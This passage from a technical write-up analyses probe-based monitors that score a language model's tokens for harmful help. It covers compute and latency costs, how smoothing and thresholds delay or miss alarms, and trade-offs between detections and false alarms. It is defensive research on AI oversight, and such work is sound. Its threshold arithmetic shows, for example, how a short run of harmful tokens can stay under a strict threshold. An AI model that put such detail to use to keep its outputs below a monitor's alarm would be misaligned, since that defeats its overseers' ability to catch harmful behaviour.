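For each token, the probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 200 billion for Kimi K3 to process one. The effect on a running system is larger than the first number suggests, because the system holds back each token until its score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs), the results were:

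| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output | none | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to a complete response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% in the paper's abstract doesn't count the extra GPU. With it, five GPUs do slightly less work than four did before, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Sharing a GPU is cheaper overall but raises the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

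Alfano and colleagues tested misuse by users, and they note that a model trying to evade its monitor is a separate problem. Still, their labels cover the model's help as well as the user's requests, and the probe caught 92.4% of the harmful help. This is better evidence for monitoring a model's behaviour than a probe that reads only prompts can provide. However, the probe may still detect harmful help mainly from the request that led to it.

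### How the threshold affects delay

Once a probe and a pooling rule are in place, the threshold determines how much evidence the monitor needs before it raises an alarm. The effect is easiest to see with the smoothing that He and colleagues use when their probe runs live:

smoothed score = 0.9 × previous smoothed score + 0.1 × current score.

In their system the current score is already an average over 16 tokens, but single tokens make the arithmetic simpler. Suppose the smoothed score is at 0.05 when the model makes its decision, and every token after that scores 0.95. After *k* such tokens, the smoothed score is

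0.95 − 0.9 × 0.9^*k*.

It passes a threshold of 0.5 after 7 tokens, 0.8 after 18 and 0.9 after 28. The same counts apply to false alarms, so a harmless passage will trigger the monitor at a threshold of 0.5 if 7 tokens in a row happen to score 0.95, while a threshold of 0.9 requires 28 such tokens. Under this rule, making the monitor tolerate longer runs of errors also makes it slower to detect a real decision.

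A higher threshold can also prevent the alarm instead of only delaying it. In the trace with ten decisive tokens, the smoothed score peaks at about 0.64 if those tokens are consecutive. The score crosses a threshold of 0.5 three tokens before the end of the run, but it never reaches 0.8, so a monitor with that threshold misses the decision.

Alfano and colleagues' probe had a similar trade-off on real traces. They also tried a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless traces.

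| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traces flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmful traces caught | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 93.1% |

They reported alarm timing only for the looser threshold. Raising the threshold on the same scores can't make the first alarm come earlier, so the stricter threshold must have caught at most 66% of harmful traces by the end of the first harmful chunk, and probably far fewer.

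As with deceptive junctures, most alarms are false when real cases are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 traces are harmful, the looser threshold catches about 94 of them and raises about 5,400 false alarms, while the stricter one catches about 80 and raises about 980. The harmless traces in the test set were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer false alarms. The looser threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. A threshold set on one kind of traffic can be far too strict or too loose for another, so operators need to check it on the traces their monitor will receive.

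A monitor can use more than one threshold. A low one can start a check that uses more compute, and a higher one can pause the model. The operator could also hold each of an agent's commands until the monitor has scored its last token, and apply a lower threshold to commands that would delete files or send data outside the company.
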